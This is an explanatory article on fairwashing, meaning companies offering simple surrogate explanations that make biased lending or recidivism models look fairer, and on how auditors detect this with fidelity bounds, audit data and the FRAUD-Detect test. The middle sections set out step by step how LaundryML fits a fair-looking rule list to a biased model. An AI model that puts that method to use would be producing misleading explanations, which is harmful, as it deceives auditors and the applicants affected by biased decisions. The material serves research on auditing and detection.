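# How training data and reference datasets help auditors detect misleading explanations of biased models

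## Surrogate explanations and how auditors check them

Lenders, insurers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and how risky a defendant is. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read, and the companies that run them tend to treat them as trade secrets. When asked to explain the decisions, a company can provide a surrogate, which is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the complicated one's outputs. A surrogate might be a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and in most cases it gives the same answer as the original.

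A surrogate gives a different answer from the model in some cases, which leaves room for deception. Many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well, and some of them treat groups of people far more equally than the model does. A company whose model favours men can look for a surrogate that hardly favours them and present it as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the name fairwashing to the general practice of creating a false impression that a model is fair. They call it rationalization when the false impression comes from a surrogate fitted to be fairer than the model it is meant to explain. They also saw a legal opening for this practice, because European data protection law calls for explanations of automated decisions without saying precisely what a valid explanation is.

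### The lender, the applicants and the auditor

Suppose a lender decides on loan applications with a black-box model, whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. Some rejected applicants suspect that the model discriminates, and they complain to an auditor. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), a government regulator or a consultancy might take on this role, and users could also band together to do the audit themselves.

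*Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, describes how the dispute might then proceed. The applicants give the auditor their data and the decisions they received, which together form the suing set. When the auditor demands an explanation, the lender withholds its model and provides a surrogate, which the auditor can run on any applicant. The auditor runs the surrogate on the suing set to check whether it reproduces the decisions the applicants received and whether it treats the groups alike. If it does both, the lender appears to have done nothing wrong.

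Disputes over lending models do occur, although the known one here was not about a surrogate explanation. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state of Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It also alleged that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than White ones, and that Earnest sent rejected applicants inaccurate notices of the reasons. Because the company settled, these remain allegations.

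### What a rule list looks like

Much of the work on rationalization uses rule lists as surrogates. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules with a default answer at the end. The first rule that fits a case decides it, and the default covers every case that no rule fits. An invented list for the lender might run:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, reject.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant earns more than $60,000, approve.
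3. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for three years, approve.
4. Otherwise, reject.

The rules apply in order, so an applicant who earns $90,000 but missed a payment last March meets the first rule and never reaches the second. By the usual count this is a three-rule list, since the default doesn't count as a rule.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a real rule list of the same length, which predicts whether a defendant in Florida will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everyone else. The list was built to be used as the model itself, rather than to explain a black box, and it mentions sex openly. The lender's list mentions neither sex nor race, but this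 is only weak evidence of fairness, because income and job tenure can differ between groups and the list may not be what decides the applications.

### Fidelity, the parity gap and the disparate impact ratio

Auditors need numbers for "imitates well" and "treats the groups alike". The first is fidelity, the share of cases in a given dataset on which the surrogate and the black-box model give the same output:

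fidelity = (cases where the two agree) ÷ (all cases)

The words "in a given dataset" matter, since the same surrogate can have a different fidelity on another set of applicants.

For fairness, the studies mostly use the parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

parity gap = (share of group A approved) − (share of group B approved)

Many papers report only the size of the gap, not its sign. A model with a gap of zero satisfies demographic parity. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it needs no record of who would have repaid, which auditors seldom have. This omission is also a weakness, because the gap shows that the groups fare differently but not whether some legitimate difference between applicants accounts for it.

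The disparate impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides them:

disparate impact ratio = (lower approval rate) ÷ (higher approval rate)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a cause for concern. The same gap can correspond to very different ratios. Approval rates of 0.90 and 0.70 give a gap of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.78, just below the threshold, while rates of 0.30 and 0.10 give the same gap but a ratio of 0.33.

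The legal consequences of a low ratio depend on the place and the date. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. Massachusetts had relied on both state and federal law against Earnest.

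### A thousand applicants

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 each in groups A and B. The table shows the model's decisions and those of the surrogate the lender presents.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved by the model | 300 | 200 |
| Approved by the model, rejected by the surrogate | 50 | 10 |
| Rejected by the model, approved by the surrogate | 10 | 50 |
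| Approved by the surrogate | 260 | 240 |

The model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so its parity gap is 0.20 and its disparate impact ratio is 0.67. The surrogate approves 52% and 48%, so its gap is 0.04 and its ratio is 0.92, which is above 0.8. The two disagree on 50 + 10 + 10 + 50 = 120 of 1,000 applicants, so the fidelity is 0.88.

The surrogate agrees with the model 88% of the time but understates the fairness gap by four fifths. An auditor who saw only the surrogate and its fidelity might therefore wrongly conclude that the explanation is roughly accurate about fairness.

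### Why high fidelity does not guarantee an accurate gap

Fidelity depends only on the number of disagreements between the surrogate and the model, regardless of which group they fall in or whether they add or remove approvals. Each disagreement adds or removes one approval in one group. In a group of 500, that changes the group's approval rate, and therefore the gap between the groups, by 1/500, or 0.002. If all 120 disagreements moved the gap in the same direction, they would change it by 120 × 0.002 = 0.24. In the example, 100 of them narrow the gap by removing approvals from A or adding them to B, and the other 20 widen it. The net effect is (100 − 20) × 0.002 = 0.16, which reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.04.

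With two groups of equal size, then, the general rule is

|surrogate's gap − model's gap| ≤ 2 × (1 − fidelity)

For groups of unequal size, write N for the number of cases and n for the size of the smaller group. There are N × (1 − fidelity) disagreements, and none of them can move the gap by more than 1/n, so

|surrogate's gap − model's gap| ≤ (1 − fidelity) × N ÷ n

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves the 1/n step for a company that changes its answers to an auditor. The same arithmetic applies to a surrogate whose predictions differ from its model's.

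A surrogate can distort the gap more when one group is small. If the lender had 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, a fidelity of 0.88 would allow the gap to move by up to 0.60. The same bound gives the minimum number of disagreements needed to hide a gap. To reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.04 with equal groups, a surrogate must disagree with the model on at least 80 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity could be as high as 0.92. With the 800 and 200 split, it need only approve 32 more members of group B than the model does, and its fidelity could reach 0.968. An auditor who required 95% fidelity would reject the first surrogate but accept the second.

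The counting argument gives only a limit. A short rule list can't single out individual applicants, because each rule applies to everyone who fits it, and some of the resulting disagreements will move the gap in the wrong direction for the lender. Experiments suggest that readable surrogates can still come close enough to the limit to be useful to a dishonest company.

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML, a program that searches for rule lists that imitate a black-box model but appear fairer. One test used Adult Income, a public dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The black-box model had a gap of 0.13 between men and women on the suing set, and LaundryML found a rule list with a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On the Florida reoffending data, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the fidelity was only 0.748,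 which alone should make an auditor suspicious.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, did better on similar data by using logistic regression as the surrogate instead, which adds up weighted inputs to reach a decision. They required surrogates to have less than half the model's unfairness, on four measures, and still got fidelities above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on Taiwanese credit card defaults. The credit card data is the closest to the lender's business, but that result is weak evidence because the models had parity gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03. By the bound above, a surrogate could halve such a gap by disagreeing with the model on fewer than one case in a hundred. The Florida models had gaps of 0.24 to 0.28, so the 81% is more informative. All the models were yes-or-no classifiers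 on public tables of data, and the percentages are not forecasts for a working lender.

### Is the model unfair, and did the surrogate mislead on purpose?

An auditor who has all 1,000 decisions and knows each applicant's group can calculate the gap of 0.20 without the surrogate. The surrogate's smaller gap of 0.04 doesn't prove that the lender built it to mislead, because a surrogate built in good faith can also understate the gap.

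By an honest surrogate is meant one fitted only for fidelity and simplicity, with no aim of looking fairer than the model. Suppose that in both groups it approves the same share T of the applicants whom the model approves, and the same share F of those whom the model rejects. A formula that Shamsabadi and colleagues derive then reduces to

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap

Since T − F is below 1 unless the imitation is perfect, the gap shrinks even if no one intends it to. With T = 0.88 and F = 0.12 in the example, the surrogate approves 264 + 24 = 288 members of group A and 176 + 36 = 212 members of group B. Its fidelity is still 0.88, and its gap is 0.152. A surrogate built honestly, with evenly spread errors, would therefore have hidden about a quarter of the gap, while the lender's surrogate, with a gap of 0.04, hid four fifths of it.

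That contrast is suggestive, but real errors are rarely spread so evenly. An honestly fitted surrogate might make more errors in one group because that group is smaller or more varied. Errors can also cancel out. If the surrogate wrongly approved 30 people and wrongly rejected 30 in each group, it would reproduce the gap of 0.20 exactly, again with a fidelity of 0.88. Proving intent would require more evidence, such as the lender's instructions to its engineers or a pattern of errors that honest fitting seldom produces. FRAUD-Detect, a test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, looks for such a pattern.

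The two questions can have different answers. A lender with a badly biased model may explain it in good faith with a surrogate that happens to make it look less biased. Another lender may have a gap small enough to be legal and still deliberately choose an explanation that makes the gap look smaller. The Earnest allegations involved both kinds of question. The allegation about college default rates concerned how the model treated people, while the one about inaccurate notices concerned what the company told them, though a notice can be inaccurate through carelessness.

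### When the company changes the answers

So far, the lender has truthfully reported what its model decided, so the auditor can check the misleading surrogate against the real decisions. Audit manipulation removes that check because the company gives the auditor different model outputs from those that users receive.

In the example, the lender could run the auditor's test applicants through the surrogate and return the results as the model's own answers. The auditor would then measure a parity gap of 0.04 and an explanation fidelity of 1.00. Both figures would look better than under rationalization but would be false. The lender needn't replace every answer. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, altering two answers is enough to hide a disparity of 0.01.

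A case outside fairness shows the same behaviour. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then run the same searches and deleted what it found. A company can also deceive auditors by showing them a compliant model during the audit and deploying a different one afterwards, as *Fairness Auditing* (2026) recounts from earlier work.

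Rationalization and audit manipulation therefore require different evidence. To detect a misleading surrogate, the auditor needs the model's true outputs to compare it with. If the outputs themselves may be false, more of them from the same source won't help. The auditor then needs some knowledge of the right answers, or of real decisions that the company has had no chance to adjust.

### The data an auditor may hold

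What an auditor can detect depends on what data is available and who chose it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company free to pick the audit sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data are neither balanced nor compliant. Biswas and colleagues go further and set aside all of the company's self-reported documentation because the auditor cannot verify it independently.

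| Data | What it contains | Who chooses or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Suing set | The data of people who contest their decisions, and the decisions they received | The people who complain |
| Company's sample | Cases and decisions picked out for the audit | The company |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | The company |
| Documentation | A written account of the model and its data | The company |
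| Reference sample | Data about relevant cases, collected without the company's help | The auditor |
| Private labelled dataset | A reference sample with known correct answers, whose contents the company does not know | The auditor |
| Trusted stream | A record of the system's real decisions | Someone other than the company, for the purpose of the audit |

An independent reference sample contains applicants but no decisions about them. To get those decisions, the auditor has to query the company's model, and the company can change the outputs before the auditor sees them.

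## How a fair-looking rule list is fitted to a biased model

To get past the auditor, the lender needs a rule list that agrees with its model on most of the suing set but has a much smaller parity gap. Writing one by hand would be slow, because every change to a rule affects many applicants at once. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a program, LaundryML, can do this work. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), LaundryML founded the study of rationalization, and much fairwashing research still concerns surrogates.

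The method has four steps:

1. Run the black-box model on every member of the suing set and record its outputs.
2. Search for the rule list that best combines agreement with those outputs, a small parity gap and few rules.
3. Repeat the search with some conditions forbidden, to get many more lists.
4. Pick the list that suits the company.

### The model's outputs become the right answers

Normally a program learns from examples with known correct answers, such as past borrowers who did or didn't repay. LaundryML instead trains the rule list on the model's outputs. If the model rejected an applicant, her label is "reject", even if she would have repaid. The rule list's error on these labels is the share of cases where it disagrees with the model, which is 1 − fidelity. The company only has to run its model to get the labels, so the procedure works for any kind of model.

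Fitting a fair-looking rule list to a biased model is the same task as training a classifier under a fairness constraint, except that the labels are the biased model's outputs, as Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Engineers have good tools for legitimately building fairer models, and the same tools can produce a fair-looking explanation of a biased one.

### How CORELS finds the best list

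For the search itself, LaundryML adapts CORELS, the program with which Angelino and colleagues found the Florida rule list. CORELS takes a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as "missed a payment in the past year", and looks for the list that minimizes

error + λ × length

where length is the number of rules. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the price of complexity. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

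Trying every list would take too long. With 28 conditions, there are 19,656 ordered sequences of three and nearly 11.8 million of five. CORELS avoids most of them by building lists from the top down. Later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because a case that meets an early rule never reaches a later one. The mistakes made so far, plus the penalty for the rules so far, therefore set a minimum score for every list that begins the same way. Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.10, and the penalty λ is 0.01 per rule. If the first two rules of another list already misjudge 9% of the cases, no list that begins with those two rules can score below 0.11, so CORELS discards them all.

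When no families remain, CORELS has proved that its list is the best available. On larger problems, it can stop early and return a good list without that proof, which would be enough for a company that only needs a plausible list.

### What the fairness weight does

LaundryML changes the quantity that CORELS minimizes to

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Unfairness here is the size of the rule list's parity gap on the suing set. The weight β (beta), between 0 and 1, sets how much this gap counts relative to fidelity. At β = 0 the gap doesn't count, and the search produces an honest surrogate.

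The table applies the formula to the lender's 1,000 applicants, with λ = 0.005. The second list has the fidelity and gap of the lender's surrogate from the earlier example, and the other two lists are invented for comparison. In each column, the list with the lowest score is chosen.

| Rule list | Fidelity | Gap | Rules | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful | 0.92 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.145 | 0.185 |
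| Fairer-looking | 0.88 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| Reject everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

The more faithful list scores better until β reaches about 0.22, after which the fairer-looking one scores better. At β = 0.9, the best-scoring list has no rules and rejects everyone, so it treats the groups equally but explains nothing. The company can't know in advance which β will give a convincing list, so it has to try several.

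A later program, FairCORELS, removes some of this trial and error. It minimizes a rule list's error and length while keeping unfairness below a fixed limit, according to TISL Lab's *Learning fair rule lists with FairCORELS* (2021). A company could set the limit at the level of unfairness it was willing to show, then search for the list within that limit that was most faithful to its biased model.

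### Getting many candidates

A search returns only one list, which might contain an awkward rule, so LaundryML collects alternatives. Suppose the best list uses missed payments, income and job tenure. The program repeats the search three times, each time forbidding a different one of those conditions, and puts the three new lists in a queue. It then takes the best list in the queue, searches again with each of that list's conditions forbidden in turn, and continues until it has enough lists.

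Enumerating rule lists can be slow. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) used the Florida data to test the enumeration method that LaundryML adapts, and it found only 40 lists in 6,000 seconds. Their own program took under 1,100 seconds on an ordinary computer to find all 23,354 lists that had at most two rules and a default and stayed within a generous error limit. So computing time is unlikely to prevent the attack.

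### Why so many lists fit

The attack depends on many rule lists imitating the model about equally well. Statisticians have long known that such ties are common, and Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories. In his example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the equations come within 1% of the lowest error, though each implies that different variables matter.

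The effect seems to be stronger when outcomes are hard to predict. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that researchers have proved, in specific cases, that noisy data tend to produce many models of about equal accuracy. Such models can differ greatly in fairness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes predicting reoffending as one of the noisy tasks where the effect is prevalent.

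Two of the Florida lists that Mata and colleagues found show how much the explanations can differ. One predicts reoffending from a person's juvenile record, current charge and prior offences, and is right 62.5% of the time, with a gap of 0.083 between racial groups. The other also uses sex and age, and is right 60.9% of the time, with a gap of 0.052. The two lists give different predictions for 32.5% of the people.

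Thousands of the 23,354 lists do no better than answering "no" for everyone, so the useful choice is much smaller. Only 5,679 came within nine percentage points of the best list's error, a cutoff a little better than the error from always answering "no". Smaller gaps also meant more error. Among the lists within one point of the best, the smallest gap was about 0.10, and reaching 0.02 required accepting lists up to seven points worse.

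These lists predict what defendants did, whereas a surrogate predicts what a model decided. A model's decisions are usually more regular than people's behaviour, so the counts may not apply to surrogates. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues studied surrogates directly by searching for the range of gaps available at fidelities from 70% to 98%. For a neural network's decisions, the range was wider on Adult Income than on the Florida data, even though reoffending is much harder to predict than income. How much choice a dishonest company has evidently depends on more than noise in the outcomes.

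### One explanation for the whole group

The global version of LaundryML produces one rule list for the whole suing set, and the local version produces a separate list for each person. Aïvodji and colleagues tested both in 2019 on Adult Income and on the Florida data, which they call ProPublica Recidivism after the news organization that published it.

They split each dataset into three parts. They trained a random forest on one part, used another as the suing set, and tested the forest on the third. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Breiman, who developed the method, gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

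For the global version, the researchers tried two values of λ (0.005 and 0.01) and six values of β from 0 to 0.9, and collected 50 lists for each combination. This gave 600 candidates per dataset, possibly with some repeats. They kept the lists whose gap was at most half the forest's, and from those chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
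| Records | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Conditions available for rules | 28 | 27 |
| Groups compared | Men and women | Black and White defendants |
| Forest's parity gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Chosen list's parity gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Chosen list's fidelity | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the forest | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the list | Last | 13th |

Both chosen lists have gaps just under half the forest's, probably because the selection rule didn't reward smaller gaps. A company more worried about the gap than fidelity could have picked another list from the same 600.

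The attack doesn't seem to depend on random forests or on the parity gap. On Adult Income, LaundryML also found usable lists for three other kinds of model, including a neural network, and for other measures of fairness. According to the paper's appendix, fidelity was generally better when β was small. According to one sentence in the main text, fidelity rises with β, but this looks like a mistake, since a larger β puts more weight on fairness and less on agreement with the model.

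The ranks in the last two rows come from FairML, a tool that orders a model's inputs by how much its outputs depend on them. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (2016) describes its method. An auditor who ran FairML on the surrogate would conclude that sex hardly mattered to the income decisions, although it was the second most important input to the real model.

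The fall in rank is weaker evidence of laundering than it looks. A short list uses only a few inputs, so most inputs will rank near the bottom whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Sex would rank just as low in an honest three-rule list that happened not to mention it. A low rank also doesn't mean equal treatment, since the income list still had a gap of 0.058 even though sex ranked last.

### One explanation per person

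The local version is for a single applicant who asks why the model rejected her. It takes the 10% of the suing set most similar to her, runs the same search on those people alone, and collects 50 lists. The company then picks the list with the smallest gap among those that give her the same decision as the model.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for women whom the income model had rejected and Black defendants whom the recidivism model had marked as likely to reoffend. They included only people with a gap above 0.05 among their neighbours, which left 2,634 women and 285 defendants. For every defendant in the Florida data, LaundryML found at least one list that matched the model's decision about that person. On Adult Income, it did so for 92.9% of the women at β = 0.1 and all of them at β = 0.9, the highest setting. At β = 0.9, every woman could get an explanation with no gap, and every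 defendant one with at most half the model's unfairness.

This test is much easier than the one for the global version, even though the results sound stronger, because local fidelity depends on only one person's decision. An empty rule list that rejects everybody matches any rejected applicant's decision and has a gap of zero. A high β favours such lists, as in the lender's table, so some of the perfect results at β = 0.9 may come from them. Few applicants would accept "we reject everyone like you" as an explanation, so the success rates don't measure how many people would have received a convincing one.

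The local version does help a dishonest company, because nobody sees much of the evidence. A rejected applicant can check that the list gives her the decision she got, but she has no data on her neighbours and can't calculate a gap. If two applicants compared their lists, they might find that one's list would have approved the other. But honest local explanations can conflict in the same way, because each is meant to hold only for similar people.

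### Is a fidelity of 0.748 good enough?

On the Florida data, the global list disagrees with the model's decision for one person in four. Any of those people could read the list and see that it doesn't match the decision about them, and an auditor who ran it on the suing set would find them all. The company would probably struggle to defend the list as an explanation of individual decisions.

The list may not be a bad imitation of the forest by the standards of short rule lists. In the version of the data that Mata and colleagues used, predicting that no one will reoffend is wrong about 44.8% of the time. If the forest predicted reoffending about as often as it happened, a list that always made this prediction would have a fidelity of about 0.55. This baseline is rough, but it suggests that the chosen list captured a fair amount of the forest's behavior.

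Hiding the gap also needn't reduce fidelity much. By the earlier bound, reducing a gap from 0.17 to 0.080 in two equal groups requires the list to disagree with the model on only 4.5% of cases, and fewer if one group is smaller. The list disagreed on 25.2%. A short list can't limit its disagreements to exactly the cases that reduce the gap, but much of the disagreement may come from approximating a forest with a few rules, so an honest list of the same length might not have been much more faithful. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted logistic regression surrogates under a fairness limit, and these lost little fidelity compared with surrogates fitted without one.

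An auditor would therefore have good reason to reject the Florida list as inaccurate, but its low fidelity isn't evidence that the company meant to deceive. The Adult Income list is more worrying because an auditor could accept its fidelity of 0.908 as a reasonable approximation, even though the list hides more than half of the gap. However, most people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, so a list that always predicted "no" would already match a reasonable model's predictions most of the time.

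### What the attack assumes about the auditor's data

LaundryML fits the list to the suing set, and the fidelities and gaps in the table are measured on the same people. The company must therefore know whose cases the auditor will check before it produces the explanation. In a loan dispute it usually would, since it already holds the applicants' data and knows who has complained. It doesn't need to choose the cases, although a company that could would have other ways to mislead.

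The attack also assumes that the auditor will judge the model by its explanation instead of calculating the gap from the real decisions.

The suing sets in these experiments also differed from most real groups of complainants. They were portions of public datasets and included people with favourable decisions, whereas people who contest a loan decision are mostly those who didn't get the loan. If the lender had rejected every complainant, both groups in the suing set would have an approval rate of zero, so there would be no gap to hide.

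In preliminary experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that the rule list's fidelity tended to be slightly lower on the test set than on the suing set, to which it was fitted. They warned that the explanation might work less well for people who joined the complaint later, and suggested research into detecting rationalizations. An auditor may not be able to rely on this drop, because honest surrogates also tend to fit new cases a little worse than the ones they learned from, and the 2021 experiments found that fairwashed surrogates generalized well to new cases and even to other models. To treat a drop as evidence, an auditor would at least need to know how far an honest surrogate's fidelity falls on the same people.

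## What the disputed decisions alone can reveal

An auditor might have only the suing set, the decisions those applicants received, and a surrogate to run on them. If the data include each applicant's group, the auditor can calculate the model's parity gap and disparate impact ratio among the complainants.

The auditor still can't tell from this material how the model treats everyone else, or why it decides as it does. It is also hard to tell whether the surrogate's errors come from an attempt to mislead, which is the problem FRAUD-Detect was designed to address.

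### The gap among people who complain

People who got their loan rarely complain, so suppose that half of the lender's rejected applicants join the complaint but only a tenth of the approved ones do. The complainants are then 130 members of group A, of whom 30 were approved, and 170 members of group B, of whom 20 were approved. Their approval rates are 23% and 12%. This self-selection shrinks the gap in approval rates from 0.20 among all 1,000 applicants to 0.11, which makes the model look fairer. But it also lowers the disparate impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.51, which makes the model look more biased.

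The selection of complainants can also exaggerate the gap in approval rates between groups A and B. If a campaign group recruited only rejected members of B, and only approved members of A for comparison, the gap among the people suing would be 1. The auditor can establish how these people fared, but needs data about other applicants to estimate the gap for everyone.

### Reasons that fit every decision

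A surrogate can reproduce every decision in the suing set and still explain them incorrectly. If the lender rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods, and everyone in the suing set who lives there has also changed jobs recently, a rule list based on job tenure could match all the decisions. Its fidelity would be 1 and its gap would be the same as the model's, so comparing outputs on these people could not reveal the error. To find it, the auditor would need applicants from those neighbourhoods with long job tenure.

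*The Bouncer Problem* (2019) describes a way to build decision trees that serve as manipulated explanations yet match every decision. It contrasts them with LaundryML's surrogates, which give up some fidelity to look fairer, leaving detectable disagreements. In the paper's setting, a single disagreement between the explanation and a decision proves manipulation, which is reasonable if the company claims that its explanation is exact. If a lender offers a three-rule approximation, some disagreements will occur even without manipulation, so the auditor has to look at what kind they are.

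### How FRAUD-Detect works

FRAUD-Detect checks whether the surrogate makes the same kinds of error in both groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues reasoned that a surrogate fitted only to imitate the model should do so about equally well in both groups, while one fitted to look fair has to add approvals in one group and remove them in the other.

The auditor runs the surrogate on the suing set and calculates four rates for each group. They borrow the usual names for a classifier's successes and errors, but "true" here means that the surrogate agrees with the model, whether or not the model was right. For the lender's surrogate, the rates are:

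| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate: share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves | 250/300 = 0.833 | 190/200 = 0.950 |
| False-positive rate: share of the model's rejections that the surrogate approves | 10/200 = 0.050 | 50/300 = 0.167 |
| True-negative rate: share of the model's rejections that the surrogate also rejects | 0.950 | 0.833 |
| False-negative rate: share of the model's approvals that the surrogate rejects | 0.167 | 0.050 |

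Among the people the model approved, the surrogate rejects one in six in group A and one in twenty in group B. Among the people the model rejected, the surrogate approves one in twenty in group A and one in six in group B.

To turn this contrast into a single number, FRAUD-Detect uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each of the four rates, the auditor takes the value in group A, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of A's value divided by B's, and adds up the results:

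0.833 × ln(0.833/0.950) + 0.050 × ln(0.050/0.167) + 0.950 × ln(0.950/0.833) + 0.167 × ln(0.167/0.050) ≈ 0.16

If the result is above a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. The honest surrogate from the earlier example, with a true-positive rate of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.12 in both groups, has a divergence of 0, even though its gap is 0.152 instead of 0.20.

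The divergence is normally defined for probabilities that add up to 1, but each group's four rates add up to 2. Rescaling them would halve the result, to about 0.08. The paper doesn't say whether its code does this, which matters to anyone reusing the published thresholds. With a threshold of 0.1, the auditor would flag the lender's surrogate without rescaling but clear it with rescaling.

The rates have a practical advantage over the gap because each one describes people who got the same decision from the model. The gap is distorted in the suing set of 300 people because rejected applicants are heavily overrepresented. But if the people who joined were otherwise typical, the four rates should be about the same as among all 1,000 applicants. The advantage is smaller if people complain for reasons related to the surrogate's rules. If everyone in the suing set was rejected, the auditor can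 compare only the share of each group that the surrogate would approve, which is 5% of A and 17% of B in the example.

### What the theorem proves

Shamsabadi and colleagues base the test on a theorem about the amount by which a surrogate understates the gap. Write T for the surrogate's true-positive rate and F for its false-positive rate, with a subscript for the group, and write a for the share of group A that the model approves. Then

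understatement = model's gap × (1 + F_B − T_B) + a × (T_B − T_A) + (1 − a) × (F_B − F_A)

In the lender's case this is 0.043 + 0.070 + 0.047 = 0.16, the difference between the model's gap of 0.20 and the surrogate's gap of 0.04. The last two terms, which depend on how differently the surrogate treats the groups, make up nearly three quarters of the total. The first term remains even if the rates are equal. The paper calls this term irreducible and concludes that no one can completely eliminate fairwashing if the model has a gap. It uses "fairwashing" to mean any understatement of the gap, intended or not.

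That conclusion is too strong. A surrogate with perfect fidelity has T = 1 and F = 0, so it understates nothing, and the paper sets this case aside as trivial. An imperfect surrogate can also get the gap right if its errors cancel out, as in the earlier example. Its rates are 0.90 and 0.15 in group A, and 0.85 and 0.10 in group B, so the first term is 0.05, the others are −0.03 and −0.02, and the understatement is zero. The formula shows only the narrower point made earlier, that an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates in both groups understates the gap.

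The example also shows that the divergence doesn't measure how misleading a surrogate is. The surrogate that reproduces the gap exactly has a divergence of 0.023, while the honest surrogate, which hides a quarter of the gap, has a divergence of 0. A surrogate that exaggerates the gap can also have a high divergence, since swapping the two groups' rates in the lender's table leaves the divergence unchanged. The auditor should therefore check the direction of the error by comparing the surrogate's gap with the model's, which takes no extra data.

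### Why the auditor also needs a fidelity requirement

FRAUD-Detect only compares the groups with each other, so a company can evade it by making the surrogate match the model equally poorly in both. Suppose the surrogate approves 75% of the people the model approves and 25% of the people it rejects, in each group. The surrogate then approves 275 members of A and 225 of B, a gap of 0.10, which is half the model's gap. The divergence is zero, but the fidelity is only 0.75, so an auditor who also required high fidelity would reject the surrogate.

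How much protection this gives can be worked out for the lender, whose model approves half of all applicants. With the same rates in both groups,

surrogate's gap = (2 × fidelity − 1) × model's gap

At a fidelity of 0.95, a surrogate with zero divergence can hide only a tenth of the gap. To hide all of it, the fidelity would have to fall to 0.5, which the lender could achieve by rejecting everyone. In an appendix, Shamsabadi and colleagues try to prove that a surrogate can't have both equal rates and a gap of zero. They give the wrong exception because of an algebra error, but the formula above supports their main point. If the model has a gap, a surrogate can meet both conditions only when T equals F, and then its answers are unrelated to the model's.

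A fidelity requirement protects less when approvals are rare. Suppose a stricter lender's model approves 12% of group A and 8% of group B, with equal groups. A surrogate that approves three in ten of the people the model approves in each group, and no one else, has a fidelity of 0.93 and a divergence of zero. Its gap in approval rates is 0.012, compared with 0.04 for the model. But the disparate impact ratio is 0.67 for both, because the surrogate cuts both approval rates by the same proportion. An auditor who checked the ratio as well as the gap would not be misled about the disparity.

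### Does the divergence rise when a company cheats?

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on the Florida reoffending data (called COMPAS in the paper), Adult Income and the Portuguese bank's marketing data. They compared the same groups as in the LaundryML tests and, in the bank data, customers aged 30 to 60 with everyone else. For each dataset they trained four kinds of black-box model on 67% of the records and used another 16.5% as the suing set, about 1,000 people in the Florida data. They then fitted decision trees and logistic regressions to the models' decisions, with tighter and tighter limits on the surrogate's gap, and repeated everything with ten random splits.

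The divergence generally rose as the surrogate's gap shrank. In the clearest case, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence for decision trees that imitated a random forest on the Florida data. The largest difference between an honest surrogate and a fairwashed one was more than 0.6.

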